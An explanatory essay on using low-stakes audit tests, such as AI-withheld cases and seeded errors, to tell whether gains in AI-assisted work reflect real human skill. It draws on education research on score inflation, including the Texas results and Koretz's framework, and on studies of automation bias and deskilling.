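# Using low-stakes audit tests to detect inflated capability in human-AI teams

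## Why good results with AI may not show what people can do

An audit test is a second, independent measure of a skill that researchers use to check whether a gain on a more prominent measure reflects a gain in the skill itself. The method comes from education, where exam scores can rise faster than learning. Work with AI raises a similar problem, because results often improve once people have the tool, and the improvement comes from the people and the tool together. *Assisted performance* is how well a person or team does a task with the AI available, and *unassisted competence* is how well the same people can do it without the AI.

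In an invented example, twelve people in an insurance office decide which claims to pay. Each month a senior colleague rechecks a sample of their files. Before the office buys an AI tool, she agrees with 78 percent of the decisions. The tool reads each file and recommends a decision, which the claims handler accepts or changes. Six months later she agrees with 90 percent. The manager concludes that the staff have become better at judging claims, cancels a training course and lets the newest handlers work without a mentor.

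The manager may be right, since people do improve with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people who check facts, researchers tested the same pool of raters in separate waves, and the raters' accuracy without AI rose from 75.1 percent to 82.7 percent as they gained experience. The researchers could see that improvement only because they had measured accuracy without AI, and the insurance manager has no such measurement. There is also some reason to doubt that the good results come from improved skill. In a survey of nearly 10,000 employees across Europe and the Americas, which Euronews reported in *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026), 64 percent admitted to having used AI to complete work they could not have done alone.

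### Three claims behind one accuracy figure

The manager could use the 90 percent to support any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would test it |
| --- | --- |
| The team does good work with the AI. | Accuracy on ordinary files, with the AI available |
| The people could do the work without the AI. | Accuracy on comparable files, with the AI switched off |
| The people can tell when the AI is wrong. | The share of the AI's wrong recommendations that they catch |

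Only the claim about good work with the AI follows from the manager's figure. Suppose the tool on its own is right about 90 files in 100. Handlers who accept every recommendation will score 90 percent and catch none of its ten mistakes. If the tool is right about only 85, handlers who correct five of its 15 mistakes and add none of their own will also score 90 percent. In both cases, the handlers' accuracy without the tool could be 60, 78 or 90 percent.

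The gains people make with AI can still be real. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average when they worked with AI. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. But the ability to solve problems alone was only moderately correlated with the ability to work well with AI. The best solo performers were likely, but not certain, to remain the best once everyone had the AI. A manager who ranks staff by their assisted results will therefore get a somewhat different order than a test without the AI would give.

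In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured how far assisted results mislead about unassisted competence. They gave 124 adults logic puzzles in three phases, and some of them could get help from a simulated AI in the middle phase only. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one of the puzzle's six objects. The researchers then used each person's speed and accuracy in the middle phase to predict the same measures in the last phase. On average, the prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. These errors are modest, since the people who had asked for help later placed about 3.4 objects correctly per minute without it. Participants also chose whether to ask, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Still, the errors ran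 in opposite directions, so a manager who compares heavy and light users of a tool by their assisted results would misjudge both.

The claim that people can tell when the AI is wrong has the most evidence against it. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows that experts are susceptible too. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments with the AI, they moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to agree with it 67 times. In 29 of those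 cases the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7 percent of all the assessments, but that total includes assessments where the AI was right, so wrong advice swayed the experts more than 7 percent of the time.

People can do good work with AI and, in the same week, fail to spot its errors. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study in which 758 knowledge workers did realistic consulting tasks. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, those who used it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. On one problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the AI's abilities, AI users were 19 percent less likely to reach the correct answer than people who worked without it.

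A result is inflated only relative to a claim. *Inflation* is the part of a gain on a measure that has no matching gain in the ability people take the measure to show. If the insurance manager claims only that the office now decides more files correctly, none of the 12-point rise is inflation. If the manager claims that the handlers judge files better, and their accuracy without the tool has risen from 78 to 80 percent, ten of the 12 points are inflation.

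### Skills never acquired, lost, or left unused

A manager may know that someone approved a bad AI recommendation but not know why. Suppose the tool recommends paying a claim for a flooded cellar that the policy plainly excludes, and three handlers with identical 90 percent records all approve it.

One of them joined after the tool arrived and has never learned how exclusions work. Medical educators have begun to call this *never-skilling*. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, takes the term from an article in *Nature Medicine* and applies it to students who progress through training without learning to reason independently, because AI has repeatedly done the reasoning for them. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) explains that this could happen when AI keeps supplying solutions, because trainees miss the difficult decisions they would have learned from. The logic-puzzle experiment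 may show the same effect on a small scale. Participants whom Wu and colleagues assigned to work without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute between the opening and closing phases, compared with 1.32 for those with cheap access to help. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. If it is real, the group with access to help learned less rather than lost skill, since both groups improved.

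Another handler has fifteen years of experience and once knew the exclusions well, but has forgotten them since starting to rely on the tool. This is *deskilling*, the loss of an ability a person once had. It is a natural fear but hard to demonstrate, because it requires a measure of the same people's ability before they used AI. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, notes that there is little data and that reports often seem to contradict each other. In one widely cited study, specialists who examine the bowel found slightly fewer precancerous growths after a period of working with AI. In another, trainee radiologists who had read X-rays with AI made fewer errors. The two studies differ in specialty, population and design, so neither refutes the other.

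The remaining handler knows that the policy excludes floods but did not stop to think about it. Tsipursky argues that people can over-rely on AI at the moment of judgement without losing any knowledge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments that illustrate this, in which people could get AI advice that was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, people with access to the advice answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right. Some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants sought the advice less and did better, which would be hard to explain if they had lost the knowledge.

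The newcomer needs teaching, the veteran needs practice, and the handler who did not stop to think might benefit more from a change in how the tool presents its recommendations than from a course on exclusions, which would waste a day. The three cannot be told apart by their results with the AI, but having each of them work a few files without it would help. The handler with the unused skill should get the flood exclusion right, and the other two will probably get it wrong. Records from before the tool was introduced could then distinguish the veteran from the newcomer.

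People who have grown used to AI help may not try very hard without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) examines this in an experiment on 354 people who solved fraction problems. The researchers took the AI away without warning and told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. This let the researchers treat a skipped problem as a sign of low persistence rather than low ability. An employer who counts only correct answers would not be able to tell the two apart.

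### What an audit test is

Schools had inflated results long before AI tools appeared. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define score inflation as a rise in scores larger than students' improved mastery of the subject would warrant. To detect it, researchers compare score trends on the exam schools are trying to improve on, the *targeted measure*, with those on an audit test of roughly the same subject. In the United States, the usual audit is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a broad federal test that teachers rarely prepare students for. If state exam scores climb steeply while scores on the national test barely move, the state gains probably overstate what students have learned. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* applied this comparison to several states, examining Texas in detail, and found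 considerable inflation.

The audit test has to be *low-stakes*, meaning that the result brings the test-taker no reward or penalty. The reason is Campbell's law, which Koretz and Béguin quote from the social scientist Donald Campbell: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. Police judged by the share of crimes they solve can raise that share by not recording unsolved complaints. Teachers under pressure can concentrate on the topics and question styles that recur in the exam. An audit test escapes most of this pressure because nobody gains by preparing for it. But, as Koretz and Béguin acknowledge, students who know that a test has no consequences may not do their best.

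Koretz and Béguin also point out that the two tests are generally not on the same scale, so their points are not comparable. Researchers therefore divide each gain by the test's *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The result is in *SD units*. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. If the average on a state exam rises by 20 points and the SD is 40, the gain is 0.5 SD. If the average on the audit test rises by 3 points and its SD is 15, the gain is 0.2 SD. The difference of 0.3 SD is an estimate of inflation.

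This method is adapted from education research and is an imperfect fit for teams that use AI. In the insurance office, the targeted measure is accuracy with the tool. The audit consists of *AI-withheld cases*, ordinary files that the manager selects in advance or at random for handlers to decide without the tool. To find out whether handlers notice the AI's mistakes, the manager also needs *seeded errors*, wrong AI outputs placed among real ones.

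The cause of the inflation also differs. In schools, it comes largely from people responding to pressure. In the office, results would be inflated even if handlers had never heard of the accuracy figure, because the tool supplies some of the answers. Pressure could add to this inflation, as Campbell's law predicts, if, for example, the manager started paying bonuses for files closed per day and handlers stopped checking the recommendations. An audit could find inflation with or without that pressure, and the manager could not tell from the size of the gap alone whether pressure had contributed.

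### When unassisted competence matters

If the tool is always available and its mistakes do little harm, assisted performance is what matters. Few employers, for example, worry about how well their accountants do long division. Unaided skill matters in an outage, when the work has to go on without the AI, and in unusual cases, where the AI is more likely to be wrong and a person has to notice and take over. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* connects both situations with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation: handing routine work to a machine may erode the skills people need when it fails.

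Many organisations keep a person in charge of the AI's decisions, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that this formal authority is insufficient if the person gradually loses the ability to exercise it. Asking supervisors whether they feel able to judge the AI's work is a poor check. The same article describes a study in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, their confidence rose even where they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and in about a third of cases the rise was unjustified.

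*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, suggests restricting trainees' access to AI tools until they have basic competence, then monitoring their skills over time. The insurance manager has done roughly the opposite. The handlers who lost their mentors have never decided claims without the tool, and one of them will probably take over the monthly check when the senior colleague retires.

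## How education researchers detect inflated exam scores

Researchers compare gains in SD units on a high-stakes exam and an audit test, using the same population of students and the same years for both. The individual children in that population can change. The usual audit test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), is given to a new sample of a state's fourth graders every few years, so researchers compare one year's fourth graders with those of, say, four years before.

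Comparing gains rather than scores removes the effect of some differences between tests. For example, if students try less hard on a test without consequences and score five points lower every year as a result, the gain is unaffected. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) rely on this assumption of a constant effect when they use NAEP as an audit in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* Koretz and Béguin accept that motivation matters less for trends than for a comparison in a single year, but they still count it as a possible source of error because effort can change over time.

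SD units also avoid a problem with pass rates, the figures the public usually sees. Suppose the students in a state improve by 0.2 SD. If the pass mark is at the original average, the pass rate rises from 50 to 58 percent. If the pass mark is two SDs above it, the rate rises from about 2 percent to just under 4. Two tests with different pass marks could therefore show very different gains in pass rates even if students improved equally on both.

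### The "Texas miracle"

In the 1990s Texas reported such large gains on its state exam, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the exam to graduate from high school, and the scores counted in the evaluation of teachers and principals, and in some cases in their pay. Teachers gave the exam to their own students. The state published the questions afterwards, and the new ones it wrote each year looked much like the old. Schools had less reason and less opportunity to inflate scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), because trained administrators ran it, each student answered only a sample of the questions, and no student or school received a score.

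Klein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND could make the cleanest comparison in fourth-grade reading, where both tests covered 1994 to 1998. Gains on the state exam ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 SD across ethnic groups. On NAEP, white students gained 0.13 SD and students of colour 0.15 SD. Subtracting the NAEP gains from the state gains gives an estimated inflation of about 0.18 SD for white students, who gained least on the state exam, and as much as 0.34 SD for the group that gained most. For comparison, third graders in small classes in Tennessee outscored those in large classes by about 0.25 SD in reading.

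Even the NAEP gains had little to do with Texas in particular. Reading scores rose nationwide in those years, and white students were the only group of Texas fourth graders who improved more than their counterparts elsewhere, by 0.08 SD.

Exam scores can be badly inflated even when students are making real progress. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texan students gained 0.25 to 0.43 SD on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than students nationwide, so they had probably learned more mathematics. The gains on the state exam were much larger, although they covered 1994 to 1998, which makes the comparison looser. In eighth-grade mathematics, Texas was only slightly ahead of the national trend on NAEP but again reported very large gains on its own exam.

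The choice of test mattered even more for judging whether Texas was treating its students equally. In 1998, white fourth graders scored a full standard deviation above black fourth graders in reading on NAEP, and the gap had widened slightly since 1994. On the state exam, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially. Part of this difference could arise if the state exam was too easy, because the best students would have no room to improve and others would appear to catch up. But that would also have held down the average gain on the state exam, so it cannot explain why that gain was so much larger than the one on NAEP.

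Klein and colleagues did not establish what caused the discrepancy. They thought it plausible that schools were spending a great deal of class time practicing the state exam's question types, and that schools with many poor and minority students were doing this the most. Some schools had hired outside contractors to help raise their scores.

### Twenty schools, five tests

The RAND researchers became curious about Texas because of an odd result in a separate project. In the spring of 1997, about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took the state exam in reading and mathematics. A few weeks later, the researchers gave the same students three other tests: a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test in which students wrote out their answers, and a science test in which they did experiments and described them.

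The researchers then calculated the correlation between the two tests twice, once with individual students' scores and once with each school's average. Correlations run from −1 to 1. A correlation near 1 means that high scores on one test go with high scores on the other, and a correlation near 0 means that one score barely helps predict the other.

| Tests compared | Correlation among students | Correlation among schools |
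| --- | --- | --- |
| The three outside tests with each other | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| The state exam with the outside tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| The state exam's reading and mathematics parts | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations between tests usually rise when researchers compare school averages instead of individual students' scores, because averaging removes much of the luck in individual scores. The correlations among the outside tests did rise, but those between the state exam and the outside tests nearly vanished. Among these schools, the correlation between average mathematics scores on the state exam and on the outside test was 0.02. Test preparation could produce this pattern if some schools did much more of it than others. It would raise a school's average on the state exam without changing its averages on the outside tests, while stronger students would still outscore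 weaker ones on every test.

It is hard to know how much weight to give results from 20 schools in one part of Texas. Schools with more poor students had lower average scores on the outside tests, as researchers nearly always find, but this relationship almost disappeared on the state exam. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, a critical review, points out that the usual relationship is clear in state exam scores across all Texan schools. The 20 schools were therefore unusual in at least one respect, and may have been in others. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. The statewide comparison of gains is much better evidence.

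### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), an earlier study, used a school district's old test instead of NAEP. The district, which was large, poor and urban, used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987. Teachers and schools were under pressure to do well on whichever test was in use. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test, which no longer counted, to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

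The district reported its results as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is average for a third grader in the spring and each tenth is one month of a ten-month school year. The median school's published mathematics score was 4.25 on the old test in 1986, fell to 3.7 when the new test arrived, and was back at about 4.3 by 1990. But on the old test, the median school in 1990 scored only 3.83, four months lower than in 1986. After the researchers adjusted for the old test's outdated national averages, that score fell to 3.7, six months below the 1990 result on the new test.

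The differences between schools were large. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower in mathematics on the old test than on the new one, and the largest gap was more than three years. Score inflation in this district had essentially no relationship to the share of minority students in a school, although the researchers had suspected that schools with many minority students would have the most inflated scores.

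The reading results are harder to interpret. The median school's score dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 when the test changed and had barely recovered by 1990. On the old test, it scored 3.4 that year, again about four months below 1986. But after the researchers adjusted for the tests' different norms, the median school did about equally well on both in 1990, so the new reading scores were not obviously inflated. The 1986 scores may have been inflated, with the effect fading once teachers stopped preparing students for that test. Alternatively, third graders may have become worse readers. The researchers could largely rule out a change in the student population as the cause of such a decline, since the share of minority students in the average school had hardly changed.

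Koretz and colleagues also checked whether students had made less effort because the test did not count. They gave roughly 135 other students a parallel form of the new test, with different questions but the same content and format, and again with no consequences. If students had stopped trying, they should have done worse than on the district's official test a few weeks before. Their median results were nearly identical, at the 78th percentile both times in mathematics and the 57th and 55th in reading. Practice on the official test may have raised the later scores a little and hidden a small drop from reduced effort, but it is unlikely to have hidden a drop of six months.

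The researchers also wrote tests that covered the same content as the district's test but used other kinds of questions, such as open-ended ones. These would be harder for anyone, so the researchers first gave them to students in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Students in the main district still scored considerably lower than their official results implied, particularly in mathematics.

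### Kentucky, Chicago and who takes the test

Kentucky showed one of the starkest contrasts between gains on a state's own tests and gains on NAEP. In the 1990s it built a new accountability system around its own tests, and scores rose sharply. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, cite a review by Ronald Hambleton and colleagues that found a gain of about three quarters of an SD on the state's fourth-grade reading test and no gain on NAEP. Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the Kentucky gains at length in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results* (1998). Several studies, including theirs and the Texas one, found gains on state tests two to six times as large as gains on NAEP.

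Teachers in Kentucky seem to have known that the gains were inflated. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. A survey cannot measure inflation, but teachers were best placed to see what had changed in the classroom, and their answers agreed with the audit.

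The economist Brian Jacob (2005) compared two tests that Chicago students were already taking, a high-stakes district exam and a lower-stakes state test. Scores on the district exam rose sharply once the district attached consequences to them, but the policy did not improve younger students' scores on the state test. Jacob also found that schools had placed more students in special education, which can raise a school's results by changing whose scores count.

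Scores on the audit test can be inflated too. Kentucky's fourth graders improved on NAEP's reading test between 1994 and 1998, but the gain was questioned because schools had left some students with disabilities out of the 1998 sample. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes how a researcher compared the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. In Texas the exclusions may have mattered more. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas was excluding a growing share of students with disabilities while the national share was falling, and that more students were dropping out or repeating a year. These changes would raise the state's NAEP average without anyone learning more, and would make the estimate of inflation too small.

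### Objections to the comparison

The two tests in these studies never cover exactly the same material. Education Next says it is unsurprising that students improve faster on an exam that follows their state's curriculum than on a generic test. If Texas claimed only that its students had mastered its curriculum, the objection would be good, and part of the gap would be real learning that NAEP did not measure. But if the claim is that students read better, the improvement should appear on any sensible reading test. Klein and colleagues ask how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country.

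Koretz and Béguin describe a panel that the board governing NAEP convened after Congress tied federal school funding to state tests. The panel decided that any growth at all on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could explain why the state gains were larger. Koretz and Béguin reply that this confuses the design of the exam with what students are supposed to learn. If students can solve a problem only when they have four answers to choose from, the multiple-choice format has inflated their scores beyond their actual skill in mathematics.

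This does not rule out differences in content. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail, and critics have raised the same problem with later work. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* criticizes a 2016 study of Texas for relying on an old comparison of a different exam in a different grade, in which the standards common to both tests accounted for only 61 percent of the questions. This criticism applies less to the 1991 study, because the district itself had chosen the audit test a few years earlier.

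Robert Linn, who worked on the 1991 study, described the method's limits in a passage that Klein and colleagues quote. Diverging trends raise the question of whether the state's gains extend beyond its own exam, but they do not prove that NAEP is right and the state exam misleading. Answering that question requires other evidence, such as a further test, a closer look at which questions students improved on, or teachers' accounts of what they have been doing.

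Other critics agree that scores were inflated but blame cheating. In the 1980s John Cannell noticed that almost every state reported that its students were above the national average, which became known as the Lake Wobegon effect after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Cannell mainly blamed dishonesty and lax test security. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps sides with Cannell against the researchers who blame high stakes and teaching to the test. Phelps considers their evidence thin and notes that the 1991 study identifies neither its district nor its tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality because taking part was politically risky, and another district withdrew weeks before the testing for that reason. The promise was understandable, but because of it nobody else can check the data.

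Phelps has a point about Texas, where the two tests differed in security as well as in stakes. Teachers gave the state exam to their own students but did not run NAEP, and cheating had been documented in the state. The 1991 study offers some evidence against cheating as a general explanation. If teachers had given out answers or corrected answer sheets, students should have done worse on the parallel form, which had new questions and which the researchers arranged. They did about as well, although only a small group took it.

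The questions on which students improve can also help distinguish drilling from cheating. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues mention a study of New York's mathematics exams in which black and Hispanic students narrowed the gap with white students by improving on material that the exams tested predictably. Preparing students for familiar questions would produce that pattern, whereas teachers who altered answer sheets would have no particular reason to favor those questions. Even if cheating were the cause, the inflated scores would be no better a guide to what students know than scores raised by drilling, though the remedy would be different.

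Low-stakes scores may themselves be unreliable if students don't take the test seriously. The parallel form is again the best evidence against this, but the students who took it were third graders, and teenagers may not try as hard. Low effort would not distort the gains if it stayed constant over time, but declining effort would reduce the gain on the audit test, which would look exactly like inflation.

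Another team at RAND seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about Texas. A few months before Klein and colleagues published their paper, David Grissmer and colleagues analysed all seven NAEP tests given between 1990 and 1996, adjusted for students' backgrounds, and rated the state's progress highly. Klein and colleagues did not adjust for background and included results from 1998. Education Next had a low opinion of both studies and advised readers to heavily discount small analyses of imperfect data.

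The disagreement is about how Texas compared with other states on NAEP. Grissmer and colleagues did not ask whether NAEP scores rose as much as scores on the Texas exam. Texas schools could have been improving faster than most, as they apparently were in fourth-grade mathematics, and still have reported gains several times too large.

### Audit questions inside the exam

Many of these disputes arise because the audit is a separate test, with different administrators and a different scale, and students may not care about it. NAEP also covers only three grades, and not every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed placing audit questions inside the high-stakes exam, and outlined five ways to do so. Students would answer both kinds of question in the same sitting and with the same motivation. If they did much better on the familiar questions than on the audit questions, or if the difference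 grew over the years, that would suggest inflated scores.

An audit question should test something that matters but break a pattern that teachers could have learned to expect. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues give the example of Pythagoras's theorem. Exam writers usually choose right-angled triangles whose sides are whole numbers, because students cannot work out most square roots by hand. Only a few small sets of whole numbers fit the theorem, and test-preparation books advise students to memorise the two most common, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13. A student who has memorised these can answer the usual question without understanding the theorem. A suitable audit question would allow a calculator and have an answer that is not a whole number.

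They tried the idea in three pilot studies on New York's mathematics exams. The state's education department gave them the opportunity, and New York suited the test because its scores were already known to be inflated. The average score on the state's eighth-grade exam had risen nearly seven times as much in the exam's first three years as the state's NAEP average did over a four-year period that included them, and the officials in charge had said publicly that the results were misleading. If embedded questions failed to detect inflation there, they would probably be little use elsewhere.

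To find the predictable patterns, the researchers grouped several years of past questions by the standard each one tested. They also compared New York's standards with other frameworks, including NAEP's, and found that New York's covered substantially less.

- In the first pilot, they inserted six audit questions into a trial that the state was running to try out new questions. Few students took each version, and they may not have tried hard, because the trial did not count.
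- In the second, they put audit questions into the real exam. This solved the problems of motivation and numbers, but each student could receive at most four.
- The third was unplanned. The state had lengthened its exam and begun to test standards that it had previously ignored, so the researchers treated the questions on those standards as the audit. This gave them more audit questions per student and very large samples, but they had not chosen the questions.

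The audit questions might have been harder than the familiar ones, so a gap between the two scores was not enough to show inflation. Researchers therefore tested whether the gap was larger for students whose teachers had more reason to drill them. The most important group was students who had scored just below the pass mark the year before. A small improvement by one of these students helps a school's pass rate, and earlier research had found that schools give them extra attention. If audit questions are merely harder, they should be about as hard for these students as for others of similar ability.

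In many trials the difference was indeed larger for students just below the pass mark and in schools with more poverty, but in a number of others the researchers found nothing. They had expected to miss some inflation because they had so few audit questions, and they concluded that the design of such questions needed more research. The pilots give reasonable evidence that embedded questions can detect inflation in groups of students, but they do not show how to measure its size.

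The researchers also could not tell which individual students had inflated scores. The difference between familiar and audit scores varied from student to student, but almost all of that variation was noise. The difference had a reliability between about −0.04 and 0.11, where reliability is the share of a score's variation that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. An estimate can be negative by chance when the true value is close to zero.

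Part of the reason is that four or six questions measure anyone's ability poorly, since a lucky guess or a careless slip changes the score a great deal. Subtraction makes matters worse. Both scores mostly reflect how good the student is at mathematics, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, while the chance errors in both remain. When two scores have the same spread, the standard formula is:

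reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

Suppose the familiar questions have a reliability of 0.7, the audit questions have a reliability of 0.5, and the two scores correlate at 0.57. The average reliability is 0.6, so the difference between the scores has a reliability of 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.07. That makes the difference nearly useless for individual students, even though each score is usable on its own. The chance errors largely cancel when averaged over thousands of students, so the pilots could still find differences between groups. The insurance manager has only twelve handlers. With half a dozen cases each without AI, the manager might learn something about the office as a whole, but a ranking of handlers by how much their results depended on the tool would be almost random.

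## Deciding what the assisted result is supposed to show

The insurance manager has to decide what the 90 percent should show before designing an audit. Koretz and Béguin consider this the essential first step in finding or writing any audit test. They admit that it may sound trite, but people have often disagreed about it, partly because they pay more attention to the exam than to the *target of inference*, the ability they infer from its scores.

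A manager can usually identify the target by asking which decision depends on the result. Cancelling the training course makes sense only if the handlers judge claims well without the tool, whereas buying more licences for the tool makes sense as long as the office does good work with it. The target should also be a claim about a particular skill, not a broad one such as "AI is making the staff worse at thinking". Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think there is good reason to worry that relying on AI impairs how people acquire and keep skills, but they note that basic cognitive abilities seem stubbornly resistant to change.

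Even "judging claims well" covers many skills, and the accuracy figure reflects some more than others. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) proposed a way to compare what a score measures with what people conclude from it in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*. Koretz and Béguin later restated their approach.

### The parts of a score

A *performance element* is anything about a person's performance that affects the score or matters to the conclusion. The term is deliberately vague. In a mathematics exam, the elements include solving equations, reading graphs and being comfortable with multiple-choice questions. If π₁, π₂ and so on stand for a student's performance on each element, the score is some function of them:

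score = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

The *test weight* of an element is the amount by which the score changes when performance on that element changes and everything else stays the same. In mathematical terms, it is a partial derivative:

test weight of element i = ∂(score) ÷ ∂πᵢ

If an exam gives 60 percent of its marks for algebra and 40 percent for geometry, the test weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A student who improves by ten points in algebra then gains six points overall. The definition also covers scores that are not simple sums. Suppose an examiner gives marks for an explanation only when the answer is right. Learning to explain then raises the score of a student who usually gets the right answer more than that of a student who rarely does.

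Each element also has an *inference weight*, which is its importance to the conclusion. There is no formula for this. Inference weights are judgements, and Koretz and Béguin acknowledge that people usually specify them vaguely and incompletely. Still, a score can support a conclusion only if the elements that matter to the conclusion are roughly the ones that move the score. Comparing the two kinds of weight divides the elements into three sets:

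- **Tested and relevant.** Algebra belongs here if the exam includes it and the conclusion is about mathematics. The two weights can still differ. In one test, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because the algebra questions often happened to use it.
- **Relevant but untested.** This set is always large when a short exam represents a whole subject. An exam that covers every official standard still leaves out most of what matters, because examiners could test each standard in many different ways.
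- **Tested but irrelevant.** An exam writer might always draw graphs that slope upwards. Students who have only practised with such graphs will do better than they should, although nobody cares which way the line slopes.

When nobody is under pressure to raise scores, a test can leave out most of a subject with little harm. Students who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the others, so a sample of topics gives a fair picture of the rest. Pressure weakens this relationship, because students can improve on the sampled topics without improving on anything else. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) quotes a warning to this effect that E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, gave in 1951, when far less depended on the results.

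### Reallocation and coaching

Teachers sometimes respond to pressure in the ways exam designers hope they will. They may spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, and scores rise because students have learned more. Cheating is the obvious way to raise scores without any learning. Koretz and his colleagues identify two subtler ways, which they call reallocation and coaching.

*Reallocation* means moving time and effort towards the material that counts most on the test. If the exam never includes probability, a teacher might drop it and spend the time on algebra. The students become better at algebra, and their algebra marks are accurate, but their total score overstates their knowledge of mathematics because it doesn't reflect the probability they haven't learned. Reallocation inflates a score only if the neglected material is important and belongs to the subject being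 tested. A school that replaces music lessons with mathematics may be making a mistake, but its mathematics results are still accurate. Koretz compares reallocation to a familiar problem in economics, in which an owner who rewards employees for the measurable part of their job gets less of the rest.

*Coaching* means concentrating on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion. A student who learns to eliminate implausible answers to multiple-choice questions will get more algebra questions right without knowing more algebra. The detail can also be real mathematics that is worth knowing. A preparation book for the Massachusetts exam told students that the exam often used the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. A student who learns the rule for that reason will appear to know more geometry than they do.

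Reallocation makes only the total mark misleading, whereas coaching also distorts the marks for individual topics. An audit therefore needs questions on topics the exam leaves out to detect reallocation, and questions on the exam's own topics in an unfamiliar form to detect coaching. Koretz (2005) explains in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching the exam closely to the official curriculum is not enough to prevent inflation.

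### When the AI supplies some of the elements

The framework assumes that one person is responsible for every element of a score. An organisation that adapts it to work done with AI has to allow for the elements the AI supplies.

Each month, an inspector at a hypothetical lift-repair company checks a sample of jobs and gives the technicians separate marks out of 100 for diagnosing routine faults, diagnosing rare faults and writing up the job. The company combines these into one score with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, because most faults are routine and customers read the reports. A year ago it introduced an AI tool that suggests the cause of a fault and drafts the report. The score has since risen by 14.5 points. The director now wants to cancel a contract for emergency support, arguing that the technicians could cope if the tool went down.

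That claim needs its own weights. Rare faults are a small share of the work, but they can trap passengers for hours, so the company gives them a weight of 0.4, the same as routine faults. Writing up gets 0.2. The company then has the technicians do some comparable jobs without the tool and checks their marks against those from before they had it.

| Element | Weight in the monthly score | Change with the tool | Weight for coping in an outage | Change without the tool |
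| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine faults | 0.6 | +20 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Rare faults | 0.1 | −5 | 0.4 | −5 |
| Writing up | 0.3 | +10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | +14.5 | | −2.8 |

The totals come from multiplying each change by its weight and adding up the results:

with the tool: (0.6 × 20) + (0.1 × −5) + (0.3 × 10) = 12 − 0.5 + 3 = +14.5

without the tool: (0.4 × −2) + (0.4 × −5) + (0.2 × 0) = −0.8 − 2 + 0 = −2.8

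If the assisted result is supposed to show that the technicians could cope in an outage, the whole gain of 14.5 points is inflation, because their ability to cope has fallen slightly.

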